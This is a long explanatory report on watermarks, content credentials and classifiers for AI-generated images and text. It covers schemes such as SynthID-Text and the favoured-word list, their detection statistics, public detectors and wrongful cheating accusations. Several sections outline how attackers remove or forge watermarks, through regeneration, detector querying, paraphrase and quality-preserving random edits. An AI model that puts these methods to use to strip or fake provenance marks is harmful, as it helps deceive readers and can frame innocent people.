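Newer watermarks withstand some attacks better. Jia and colleagues collected results for nine systems on a shared benchmark, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. After regeneration, detection rates ranged from 11.3% for RivaGAN (2019) to 99.8% for VINE-R (2025). This doesn't refute the proof, because a benchmark fixes the strength of the attack in advance and a real attacker can use a stronger one. VINE-R was also less prepared for video generation, and its detection rate fell to 36.3% when a video generator animated the marked image. None of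 the nine systems reached 40% on that test.

Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID's watermark robust to weak regeneration models. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out at scale. Hobbyists have claimed to remove the mark, but Google maintains that none of their methods work, according to the May 2026 article *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*.

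Removing a mark may also leave traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) examines five public attacks and distinguishes between removing a mark and escaping forensic checks, which an attacker may fail to do even after the mark is gone.

Forgery means putting a provider's mark on content that the provider's model did not make. For example, someone could discredit a genuine photograph of a crime by making a detector label it as AI-generated. Jia and colleagues describe a recent audit of watermarks for autoregressive image generators, which build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. In that audit, a single marked picture could be enough for an attacker to remove or imitate the mark, without access to the model's weights or the secret key.

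Google tries to prevent people from copying a mark onto another picture by making each mark depend on the picture that contains it. Gowal and colleagues also suggest checking a suspect picture against a store of media fingerprints from the provider's real outputs. A forger would then have to match a stored fingerprint as well as reproduce the mark. But the store is expensive to keep and produces more false matches as it grows.

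### SynthID in use

OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026 for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface (API). OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company wanted a signal that remains when Content Credentials are lost. OpenAI extended the watermark to supported audio on 31 July. It also runs a public checker for its own content. If the checker finds neither a watermark nor credentials, OpenAI draws no conclusion about the file's origin.

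In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public, having previously limited it to selected testers. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that the detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and that Apple will join "soon". In May, InfoQ (2026) had also named the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as an adopter of SynthID, but the detector doesn't list it.

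Google says SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026. By October, the count had passed 180 billion items, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). These numbers measure how much the participating companies generate, not what share of all AI-generated media is marked.

The portal returns one of two results, "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". A positive result means someone probably generated or edited the file with a participating AI tool, so a genuine photograph with a small AI retouch could also test positive. Rijo reports that for still images, the portal shows only whether a watermark exists.

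Google says that false detections are very rare. But people make about a million verification requests a day, and the 0.1% rate from the SynthID-O test would mean 1,000 false detections for every million unmarked files. The portal may well use a stricter threshold.

### Should everyone have a detector?

Public access lets a journalist check a picture without asking the provider, and lets outsiders test the provider's claims about accuracy. Simons wants access to be even easier, and objects that Google's portal requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

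But a detector's answers also help attackers. Someone trying to remove or forge a watermark can use them to check whether an attempt worked. With enough answers, an attacker may be able to build an imitation of the detector and test attempts on it without the provider seeing or limiting them.

Limits on queries can help because a checker usually needs one answer per file, while an attacker may need many answers about variants of it. Google's portal has daily limits and bans automated bulk checks. It deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a short signature for 24 hours, which could help Google notice repeated attempts. An attacker also learns less from a yes or no than from an exact score.

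The same limits hinder honest users with many files, such as a newspaper with a large archive or a researcher measuring the false positive rate. Google's compromise seems reasonable for someone with one suspicious picture, but it makes an independent audit of the detector much harder. OpenAI accepts one file at a time on its website but also offers checks through its API, which organisations can build into their own software.

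Gowal and colleagues mention a possible future design in which the hidden message includes a digital signature, which anyone could verify but only the provider could create. The message would have to be longer than the 136 bits SynthID-O has room for, because a standard Ed25519 signature takes 512 bits. Attackers could still try to remove the watermark.

### Open-weight models

Anyone running an open-weight model can easily leave the watermark out of its pictures, so a watermark's coverage is, as Jia and colleagues put it, "a property of deployment". SynthID-Image and Pixel Seal are separate programs that run after the model has finished, and the model works without them. A mark in the starting noise is also optional, because whoever runs the model chooses the noise.

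Some researchers build the mark into the model's weights instead. Stable Signature (2023) alters the part of a diffusion model that produces the final pixels, so anyone who runs the model unchanged gets marked pictures. But a user who has the weights can change them, which may remove the mark.

Gowal and colleagues warn that watermarks become particularly easy to remove when attackers can study the encoder or decoder directly, and that what the attackers learn may also work against similar systems that companies keep private. A developer who publishes the watermarking software so that every user of an open model can add and check watermarks therefore makes them less secure.

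The gap matters most for deliberate deception, because someone who wants a fake photograph to pass as real has a good reason to pick a model that doesn't watermark its output.

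## How is AI-generated text watermarked?

A provider has to hide a text watermark in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. The main schemes do this during generation, when a program samples each token.

### A key in place of chance

After "The weather today was cold and", a model may assign "grey" and "overcast" about the same probability, and a random number determines which one it writes. In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a short weather report that has 128 possible versions because several of its words have an equally good alternative.

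To add a watermark, the provider replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding tokens. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can recompute them and test the text against them. The detector doesn't need the model, the prompt or the original probabilities, which someone who finds a paragraph online wouldn't have.

### Aaronson's proposal of 2022

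Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, devised a scheme of this kind in autumn 2022. In the simplest case, which Aaronson explains in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the candidate tokens are equally probable. The program uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number for each candidate, then picks the candidate with the highest number.

Unequal probabilities need a more careful rule. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ and receives a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, the program picks the token with the largest value of

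$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

Suppose "grey" has a probability of 60% and receives 0.3, while "overcast" has 40% and receives 0.8. The values are $0.3^{1/0.6} \approx 0.13$ and $0.8^{1/0.4} \approx 0.57$, so the program writes "overcast". Over all possible values of the numbers, the program chooses "grey" exactly 60% of the time. But the chosen tokens tend to have numbers close to 1, while the numbers for tokens in a person's text average one half, so the detector adds up a score based on these numbers over the whole text.

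Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a watermarking prototype that needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. OpenAI's leaders decided against using it. According to Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, they worried mainly that customers would dislike the idea and move to a competitor that didn't watermark.

### The favoured-word list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that is easier to analyse. For each new token, the program does the following:

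1. It computes a hash of the previous token and uses it to start a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and all others.
3. It raises the probabilities of the favoured tokens.
4. It samples the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

A strict version bans every token that is not favoured. This produces bad text when the only word that fits is banned, as "Obama" may be just after the model has written "Barack". The softer version multiplies the odds of each favoured token by a fixed factor, which was about 7.4 in the researchers' main test. If two words are equally likely and only one is favoured, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if a word that is not favoured has a probability of 99.9%, its probability stays above 99%.

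To test a text, the detector rebuilds the list at each position and counts the favoured tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is favoured and $G$ of the text's $T$ tokens are on their lists, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The test statistic $z$ is the number of favoured tokens minus the number expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation of that number. Suppose half of all tokens are favoured and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 of them. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so $z$ is about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues classify a text as watermarked when $z$ exceeds 4, which should happen for about three unmarked texts in 100,000.

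A text with 13 favoured tokens out of 20 has the same share, 65%, but its $z$ is only about 1.3. About 13% of 20-token texts written by people would have at least that many by chance. At a constant share of 65%, $z$ equals $0.3\sqrt{T}$, so a text must be four times as long to double its score and about 180 tokens long to reach 4. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens, according to United Nations University.

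Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, written by a small open model, and detected 98.4% of them. On average, 159.5 of the 200 tokens were favoured. They mostly missed texts where the model had little choice of words, often because it was reproducing memorised text.

The stated false positive rate depends on the tokens behaving like independent coin tosses. If a person repeats a phrase that happens to contain a favoured token, the count rises even though the text has no watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the $z$-test produces more false positives in practice than its formula predicts.

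### Facts, code and proofreading

All these schemes depend on the model having a real choice of next token. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the only correct continuation is "Mathematica", so a watermark can't do anything. If a factual text has so few open choices that only 55% of its tokens are favoured, $z$ falls to $0.1\sqrt{T}$, and the detector needs 1,600 tokens to reach $z = 4$.

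Proofreading leaves even less room for a watermark. Suppose a doctor asks a model to correct the grammar in a letter of 300 tokens, and the model copies 288 and changes 12. About 144 of the copied tokens will be favoured by chance. Even if all 12 corrections are favoured, the total is 156, compared with 150 expected by chance, and $z$ is only 0.7.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says code generally carries less of the watermark than other text because much of it has to be exact. But Aaronson thinks most code leaves plenty of choice, since programmers can vary the names, the spacing and the order of many steps. Both could be right, because the watermark is weaker when the model gives one next token most of the probability, and a model may do that even when many different programs would work.

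### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is the scheme that Dathathri and colleagues describe in their 2024 *Nature* paper. The secret key and the last four tokens give every word in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. Here is an example with three rounds:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
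| damp | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The program first draws eight candidates at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word usually appears several times. Suppose it draws "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "damp" once.

1. In the first round, "overcast" beats "grey" in two matches, and "grey" meets another "grey" and goes through. "Overcast" and "damp" tie, and "damp" wins a coin toss.
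2. In the second round, "grey" beats "overcast". "Damp" and the other "overcast" tie, and "overcast" wins the toss.
3. In the final, "overcast" beats "grey", and the program writes "overcast".

The winner's scores were 1, 0 and 1, an average of two thirds. For a text of $T$ tokens and a tournament of $m$ rounds, the detector computes the average over every token and round:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t)$$

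where $g_\ell(x_t)$ is the 0 or 1 that token $x_t$ receives in round $\ell$. Text written without the key should average about one half.

The first round shows why choice matters. If the two candidates in a match are different words, the winner scores 1 with a probability of three quarters, because it scores 0 only when both do. If they are the same word, the probability is one half. The expected score is therefore

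$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\,P(\text{the two draws differ})$$

With two equally likely words, this is 0.625. If the model is 99% sure of one word, it is about 0.505, hardly different from unmarked text. Each later round adds less evidence than the one before, because every round uses up some of the available choice. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

Larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, so progress in AI may make text harder to watermark.

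### When the probabilities stay the same

If exactly two candidates compete in each match, SynthID-Text preserves the model's probabilities for a single token on average over the random numbers that the key could produce. Two different words are equally likely to have the higher score, so neither gains an advantage.

With three candidates, the draw is no longer fair. Suppose "grey" fills two of the three places and "overcast" fills one. A fair draw would choose "overcast" a third of the time, but because both copies of "grey" have the same score, "overcast" wins five times in twelve. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for providers who want a stronger watermark and can accept some loss of quality.

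Preserving the probabilities of a whole response requires another rule. If the same four tokens occur twice, the key produces the same scores both times, and the repeated bias can push the text into loops. The program therefore switches the watermark off whenever those four tokens have already been used in the response. Providers can extend the rule across several responses, but this makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect and requires more computing. Google's deployed version applies the rule to one response at a time. Each answer is as probable as it would be without a watermark, but several answers to the same prompt may be more alike.

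### The *Nature* study

Dathathri and colleagues tested this version on live users of Google's Gemini chatbot. They sent a random share of requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, and compared ratings across nearly 20 million responses. The watermarked model's share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and its share of thumbs-down ratings 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

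They also asked people to compare a smaller Google model's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

The researchers compared SynthID-Text with Aaronson's scheme on texts of equal length, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. SynthID-Text detected more of the watermarked texts, particularly when the model had little choice of words, though the two schemes performed about equally well when it had plenty. The stronger, quality-reducing version also beat the favoured-word list, detecting many more texts for the same effect on quality. If the detector can decline to judge uncertain texts, it can reach a 95% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate on the texts it does judge.

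The tournament added 0.57% to the time a small model took to write each token.

### Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude would watermark its text, using a version of SynthID-Text, to comply with EU law. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. The mark contains no information about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation.

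Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that watermark their text. By 3 December 2026 these included all current models (among them Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) and older ones as far back as Opus 3. Six of the older models may not mark their text reliably if a developer changes certain sampling settings. Claude also marks its text when customers use it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

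The mark covers only the words Claude chooses. A translation by Claude therefore carries it throughout, even if a person wrote the original. A positive result means that Claude was probably involved, but doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. As with other watermarks, a negative result is only weak evidence that Claude wasn't involved.

Aaronson expected in August that anyone would be able to run the detector. In December it was still in private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools. Selected businesses that have to check their own Claude output can also use it. Anthropic plans to widen access, but for now ordinary readers can't check whether Claude wrote a text.

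Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. Aaronson complains that Google restricted its text detector so heavily that it was little use to professors who wanted to check students' work. OpenAI said on 5 October 2026 that it was extending its provenance signals to text in the EU. It cautions in its help pages that a signal alone doesn't show how much of a text its tools generated or edited.

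### Does a watermark tamper with writing?

The Apple blogger John Gruber (2026) argues in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. He wants a model to choose the best word every time and objects to any choice that serves another purpose. The journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, quoted by 404 Media, makes a similar charge: "Anthropic declares words fungible, language random, choice meaningless."

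Anthropic argues that a random number settled word choices anyway, and that the watermark changes only where the number comes from. Aaronson adds that there is no original document for the watermark to damage, because the model's output is only a set of probabilities until the program samples from it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that even the usual "random" numbers come from a computation.

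Gruber describes the scheme as a favoured-word list and concludes that it must, by definition, make the text worse. That concern is reasonable for a favoured-word list, which shifts the model's probabilities, but not for a tournament between pairs. In a later post, which a reader quotes under Aaronson's article, Gruber accepts that a watermark might leave quality unchanged but thinks it highly unlikely. The mathematics supports Anthropic's position, provided that each match in its version has only two candidates, as its description implies.

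Gruber is more persuasive about the evidence from Gemini. A reader who gets "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better is unlikely to click thumbs-down, so the ratings could miss small losses of style. The proof about probabilities is the stronger argument that quality is unchanged.

Some of the affected choices matter a good deal, although Anthropic describes them as "low-stakes". In the hospital's letter, the watermark would help determine whether the patient is told to rest for two "days" or two "weeks". An ordinary random draw would be just as arbitrary, so the remedy is to use a better model or have a doctor check the letter.

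Critics also complain that watermarks can harm people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* describes communications teams that use Claude only to tidy or translate a press release and end up with an AI signature on it. Tidying would rarely leave enough evidence to detect the watermark, as the calculation for the doctor's letter showed, but translation would. The developer James Padolsey, whom Gruber quotes, fears that suspicion will fall on ordinary users while the mark stays "weakest against deliberate deception".

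### Editing, paraphrase and translation

Light editing usually leaves a long text detectable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens in a text of 1,000, all of them originally favoured. Each change can also make the next token unfavoured, because that token's list depends on the one before it. In the worst case, 600 favoured tokens remain and $z$ is still about 6.3.

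Schemes that use more of the preceding text are more sensitive to editing. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that a changed token alters the computed numbers for every position that depends on it. In SynthID-Text, which uses four preceding tokens, one replaced word can disturb five scores. But when a scheme uses only one preceding token, the same context recurs more often, which leads to the problem with repeated phrases.

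Paraphrase and translation do more damage because they replace most or all of the words. Aaronson said in 2022 that the scheme would not detect text that another AI had paraphrased, and Anthropic lists both paraphrase and translation among the reasons Claude's mark may disappear. But Gruber cites a paper in which a watermark survived translation from English into German. Tests of paraphrasing have had mixed results, partly because paraphrases often leave some phrases intact.

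### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that no watermark can resist every attacker if two assumptions hold. They define a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without seriously reducing quality. The assumptions are about what this attacker can do:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed output is as good a response to the prompt as the original.
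- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Repeated changes of this kind must also be able to reach the wide range of other good responses fairly quickly.

By the theorem, such an attacker can, with high probability, turn a marked output into an unmarked one that is at least as good. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of which scheme the provider uses. This works because a detector with a low false positive rate must treat most good responses as unmarked, so an attacker who moves far enough among the good responses will almost certainly reach an unmarked one.

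The new text doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. For example, a student who wants an essay without a watermark only needs one that would get the same grade as the original.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on news articles written by Llama 2, an open model from Meta. These are the average $z$-scores:

| Scheme | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured-word list (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | 6.2 | 1.6 |
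| Unigram, a related scheme | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| EXP, which preserves the model's probabilities | 3.5 | 0.7 |

All three averages fell below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the original texts only slightly. However, the quality scores cover only texts from which the researchers had removed the mark, so they don't show how often an attempt would ruin the text.

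One reply to the theorem is that its assumptions may be hard to meet in practice. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates the theorem formally, requiring the attacker's changes to settle into a stable pattern over all responses above a minimum quality. An attacker who has a proof that this eventually happens still doesn't know how long it will take for a real essay, or whether an automatic judge of quality is good enough to guide the process. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

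Another reply is that a watermark can be useful without being strong. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that weaker marks can make cheating and misinformation harder, and can help developers keep AI-written text out of training data. Aaronson accepts that no method is likely to be foolproof, but hopes that marks in a text's underlying concepts, instead of its individual words, will be much harder to remove. Early versions seem to work but have no theoretical guarantee.

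### Imitation

Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text's watermark is vulnerable to imitation as well as removal. A forger could make a person's own essay look AI-generated, or blame a company for offensive text that its model did not generate.

A watermark detector that anyone can run is difficult to build without helping forgers. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) sets two requirements. The mark must survive a defined set of permitted changes, and nobody without the signing key may produce a text that passes, unless it is a permitted variation of one the provider marked. The paper proves that such a scheme exists if three components do: a digital signature, a watermark that can carry the signature, and a summary of the content that stays the same under the permitted changes.

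The exception for permitted variations matters because a mark that survives small edits also survives one that reverses the meaning. If someone moved the decimal point in the hospital's letter after the model wrote it, nearly all of the watermark would remain, and the detector would still attribute the letter to the hospital's model.

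## What follows when marks are missing or disagree?

Most files have neither a Content Credential nor a watermark that anyone can detect, and Young and colleagues expect this to continue until Content Credentials are more common. An unmarked file could have any of these histories:

- A person made it with a camera or program that adds no marks.
- An AI model made it, and whoever ran the model didn't mark the output.
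- A platform removed the credential, or someone removed the marks on purpose.
- Compression, cropping or paraphrasing damaged the watermark too badly to detect.
- The mark is still there, but the detector works only for another provider's marks or can't reach the database of manifests.

Jia and colleagues warn that treating all of these as "no credential" makes honest files look suspicious and makes it easy for deceivers to escape notice.

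A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 pictures a newspaper receives are AI-generated, 40% of those have a detectable mark, and no genuine photograph has one. Of the 880 unmarked pictures, 180 are AI-generated, so a missing mark lowers the probability that a picture is AI-generated from 30% to about 20%. But people who want to deceive can choose tools that add no mark. If only 5% of the AI-generated pictures had one, the probability would fall only to about 29%. The newspaper rarely knows which figure applies to the picture in front of it, so it can't judge the picture by the missing mark alone.

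A missing camera credential is poor evidence that media was made by AI. Young and colleagues worry that as credentials spread, people will grow suspicious of media without them. This could discredit genuine footage of human rights abuses from witnesses who had no device that could attach credentials.

An examiner with an unmarked file has three other options: media fingerprints, the provider's own records, and classifiers.

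### Media fingerprints

A media fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file and compares with stored codes. One simple method shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then records a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. Two pictures match if their 64-bit codes differ in only a few places. Other methods break the picture into waves or use a neural network. Platforms already use fingerprints to find known child abuse images and copyrighted videos.

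Fingerprinting can identify a file that nobody marked in advance, but only if someone stored the fingerprint of an earlier copy. The file can still match after small changes, even ones that matter, such as a changed digit in a photographed prescription.

Different pictures can also share a fingerprint by accident. If unrelated pictures match once in every billion comparisons, a search of 100 billion stored pictures returns about 100 false matches. Attackers can also alter a picture to avoid a match or produce a false one. Young and colleagues, like C2PA, therefore want a person to review possible matches, which requires storing small copies of the pictures as well as their fingerprints.

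### A provider's own records

A provider that keeps its past outputs can search them for a disputed file. An ordinary hash makes an exact copy easy to find, but finding an edited copy requires a search for similar files, which has the same kinds of error as fingerprinting. A failed search is evidence only about that provider and the period its logs cover.

Even an exact match with a stored output doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. A student might paste her own essay into a chatbot, ask it to correct the spelling and get back almost the same text. A search of outputs alone would find the essay, and only the stored prompt would show that she had written it. Jia and colleagues add that service records can link a request to an account and a model version but can't identify a person with certainty, because people share accounts and thieves take them over. The person who published a file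 may also not have generated it.

*Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a suspect image by trying to regenerate it, instead of searching stored outputs. A program slightly alters each input picture before the generator uses it. Later, a second program estimates the suspect image's input, and the provider runs the generator on that estimate and compares the result with the suspect image. The researchers tested this on Pix2Pix and CycleGAN, two older models that turn one picture into another. The method can't help with images that a provider generated before adopting it.

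### Classifiers for text

Of these options, only AI-text classifiers need no earlier record of the text. Some measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Others are trained on large collections of human and AI writing.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial classifiers in the versions available in June 2026. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For the AI samples, three leading models wrote 297 passages from a basic prompt and another 297 imitating a particular author.

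| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, basic prompt | 0% | 1% | under 1% |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| The same, scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

These are good results for undisguised text, but Epoch AI didn't test paraphrasing tools or manual editing. The zeros also don't prove that a classifier never flags an honest writer's work. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.6% would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing no false positives on 495 independent passages.

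How an institution uses a classifier can raise the classifier's error rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release, and found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled them "AI". Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI use made Pangram's false positive rate much higher. Doing this and also accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's about tenfold. Applicants also submit several essays each. If the false positive rate were 1% per essay and errors were independent, an honest applicant with five essays would have nearly a 5% chance of at least one false flag.

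Good classifiers can disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI-generated. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which classifier was wrong.

Free research tools vary far more. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers, using only documents from before ChatGPT to measure false positives. False positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for Log-rank. A low rate doesn't show that a detector catches AI text, because one that never flagged anything would also score 0%.

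Park and colleagues then compared the manuscripts with versions that professional editors had corrected. Editing lowered one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 19.9% to 27.3%, although the writers and content were the same. One researcher works for the editing company that supplied the documents. The company has an interest in the subject, but these mixed results don't obviously favour it.

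### Are some writers at greater risk?

Concern about unfairness goes back to a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged a large proportion of English-test essays by Chinese students but rarely flagged native speakers' texts (*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, 2025). *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports Turnitin's reply that its own detector showed a significant difference only for texts under 300 words. The paper also mentions anecdotal reports of false flags on autistic people's writing.

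Later evidence on whether detectors are biased against non-native writers is mixed. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that Liang's dataset was small and cites work in which carefully developed detectors were not biased. But *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that audits have repeatedly found higher false positive rates for non-native writers. It suggests that detectors largely measure how typical a text is, which would put anyone who uses common words and familiar patterns at risk of being falsely flagged. *BAID* (2025) also found that detectors perform unevenly on dialect and informal English.

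*AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, concludes that there is no universal accuracy figure. It mentions one study that found no false positives among 160 genuine student assignments, but says that errors are worst for students who learned English later. Bias therefore seems to depend on the detector and the setting, and a school can't rule it out from a vendor's average.

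### Mistaken accusations

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated" and says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs.

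The university also says it immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's AI detector, but documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC indicate that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025. The quarter of referrals that were dismissed isn't a false positive rate, because some referrals had nothing to do with AI and a dismissal may mean only that the evidence was too weak.

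In January 2026 a New York court ruled in a similar dispute, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), that the university's process had been unfair and ordered it to clear a first-year student's record. Turnitin had scored the student's essay as 100% AI-generated, according to the law firm LCW (2026). Newsday reports that two other detectors had classified it as human-written, and that the judge criticised the university for failing to consider those results. The judge also objected that the same professor had made the initial decision and ruled on the appeal.

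### Classifiers for images and video

Detectors of fake images often fail when a picture has been copied or transmitted in an unfamiliar way. Jia and colleagues collected results from a benchmark that includes re-digitised pictures, such as a photograph of a print or a screen. The best detector was 89.6% accurate overall but only 64.3% accurate on re-digitised fakes. Another detector's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 0.1%, which means it classified almost every re-digitised fake as real.

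Video detectors are also inconsistent. On a benchmark of more than 440,000 videos from 31 generators, one detector scored 89.1% on videos generated from a still image and 61.2% on videos from closed commercial generators. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random AI video as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%.

Young and colleagues cite research in which attacks pushed detection rates for fakes below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. In Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on attack images reduced the success rate of attacks from 41% to 2%, though a new kind of attack might succeed more often. They also point out that as a detector becomes more accurate, people trust it more, so its remaining errors do more damage. They recommend classifiers as a last resort, for media that has no credential, watermark or fingerprint match.

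### A credential and a watermark that disagree

Two marks on the same file can also disagree. A validator checks the signed manifest and a watermark detector checks the pixels, and neither result depends on the other. An AI-generated picture can therefore have a watermark that identifies it as such and a valid credential that mentions only human editing.

Nemecek, He and colleagues tested this in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 images with an open model and made seven versions of each, with different combinations of credential and watermark (Meta's Pixel Seal).

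| Valid credential | AI watermark | What the combination supports | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No conclusion about origin | 500 |
| No | Yes | AI was probably involved, but there is no signed history to compare | 500 |
| Yes | No | The signed history is the only evidence | 0 |
| Yes | Yes, and the credential discloses AI | Both signals agree | 500 |
| Yes | Yes, but the credential omits AI | The signals conflict | 2,000 |

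To make the conflicting images, the signer left out the statement that AI had made the picture. C2PA's specification allows this, so nobody had to break a signature. Of the 2,000 images, 500 were unedited and the rest had gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot before signing. At least 90% of the watermark's bits survived in every image, above the 75% threshold.

Nemecek and colleagues also submitted one picture to the public Content Credentials Verify website. The site described it as AI-generated when it had an honest manifest, but as edited by a person when it had the misleading one. The only warning in either case was that the site didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had signed the files with their own certificate.

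The proposed solution is a joint check in which software validates the manifest, looks in it for a disclosure of AI use, runs the watermark detector and compares the results. This check classified all 3,500 images correctly.

That perfect score comes from very favourable conditions. The researchers controlled the signing and the detection, and knew which watermark to look for. They used a single robust watermark and only mild edits, and nobody tried to remove or forge the mark. If someone had removed it, the joint check would have found a valid credential and nothing to contradict it. Every test image was AI-generated, so the experiment doesn't show how often the check would wrongly flag a human photographer's image. It also leaves out the most common honest case, a real photograph with a credential and no watermark.

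The experiment shows that the contradiction can occur and that comparing the two results is technically easy. In practice, though, an examiner would need access to many providers' detectors.

### Microsoft's sixty combinations

Young and colleagues asked how a checker should combine credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. They assumed that a provider such as Microsoft generates and signs a file on its own secure servers, and stores the manifest where both the watermark and the fingerprint can lead back to it. The checker then works in order:

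1. It looks for a manifest in the file and compares the manifest's hash with the file. If they match and the signature is valid, the check is complete.
2. Otherwise it looks for a watermark, uses the identifier in it to find the stored manifest, and compares that manifest's hash with the file.
3. If this fails too, it searches for a matching fingerprint.

Allowing for attacks and errors, they listed 60 combinations of results. Their ratings fall into five groups:

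| Best evidence found | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A valid manifest in the file, with a matching hash | 16 | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash | 4 | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, but the hash differs | 10 | Low |
| A fingerprint match, with no usable watermark | 18 | Lowest |
| None of these | 12 | No claim possible |

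"High confidence" means the file is exactly the one the signer signed and the signed statements haven't changed. Both high-confidence routes depend on an exact hash, so the watermark only helps find a lost manifest. It can't restore high confidence in a picture that a platform has shrunk or recompressed, so many pictures on social media would get a low rating even if their watermarks survived.

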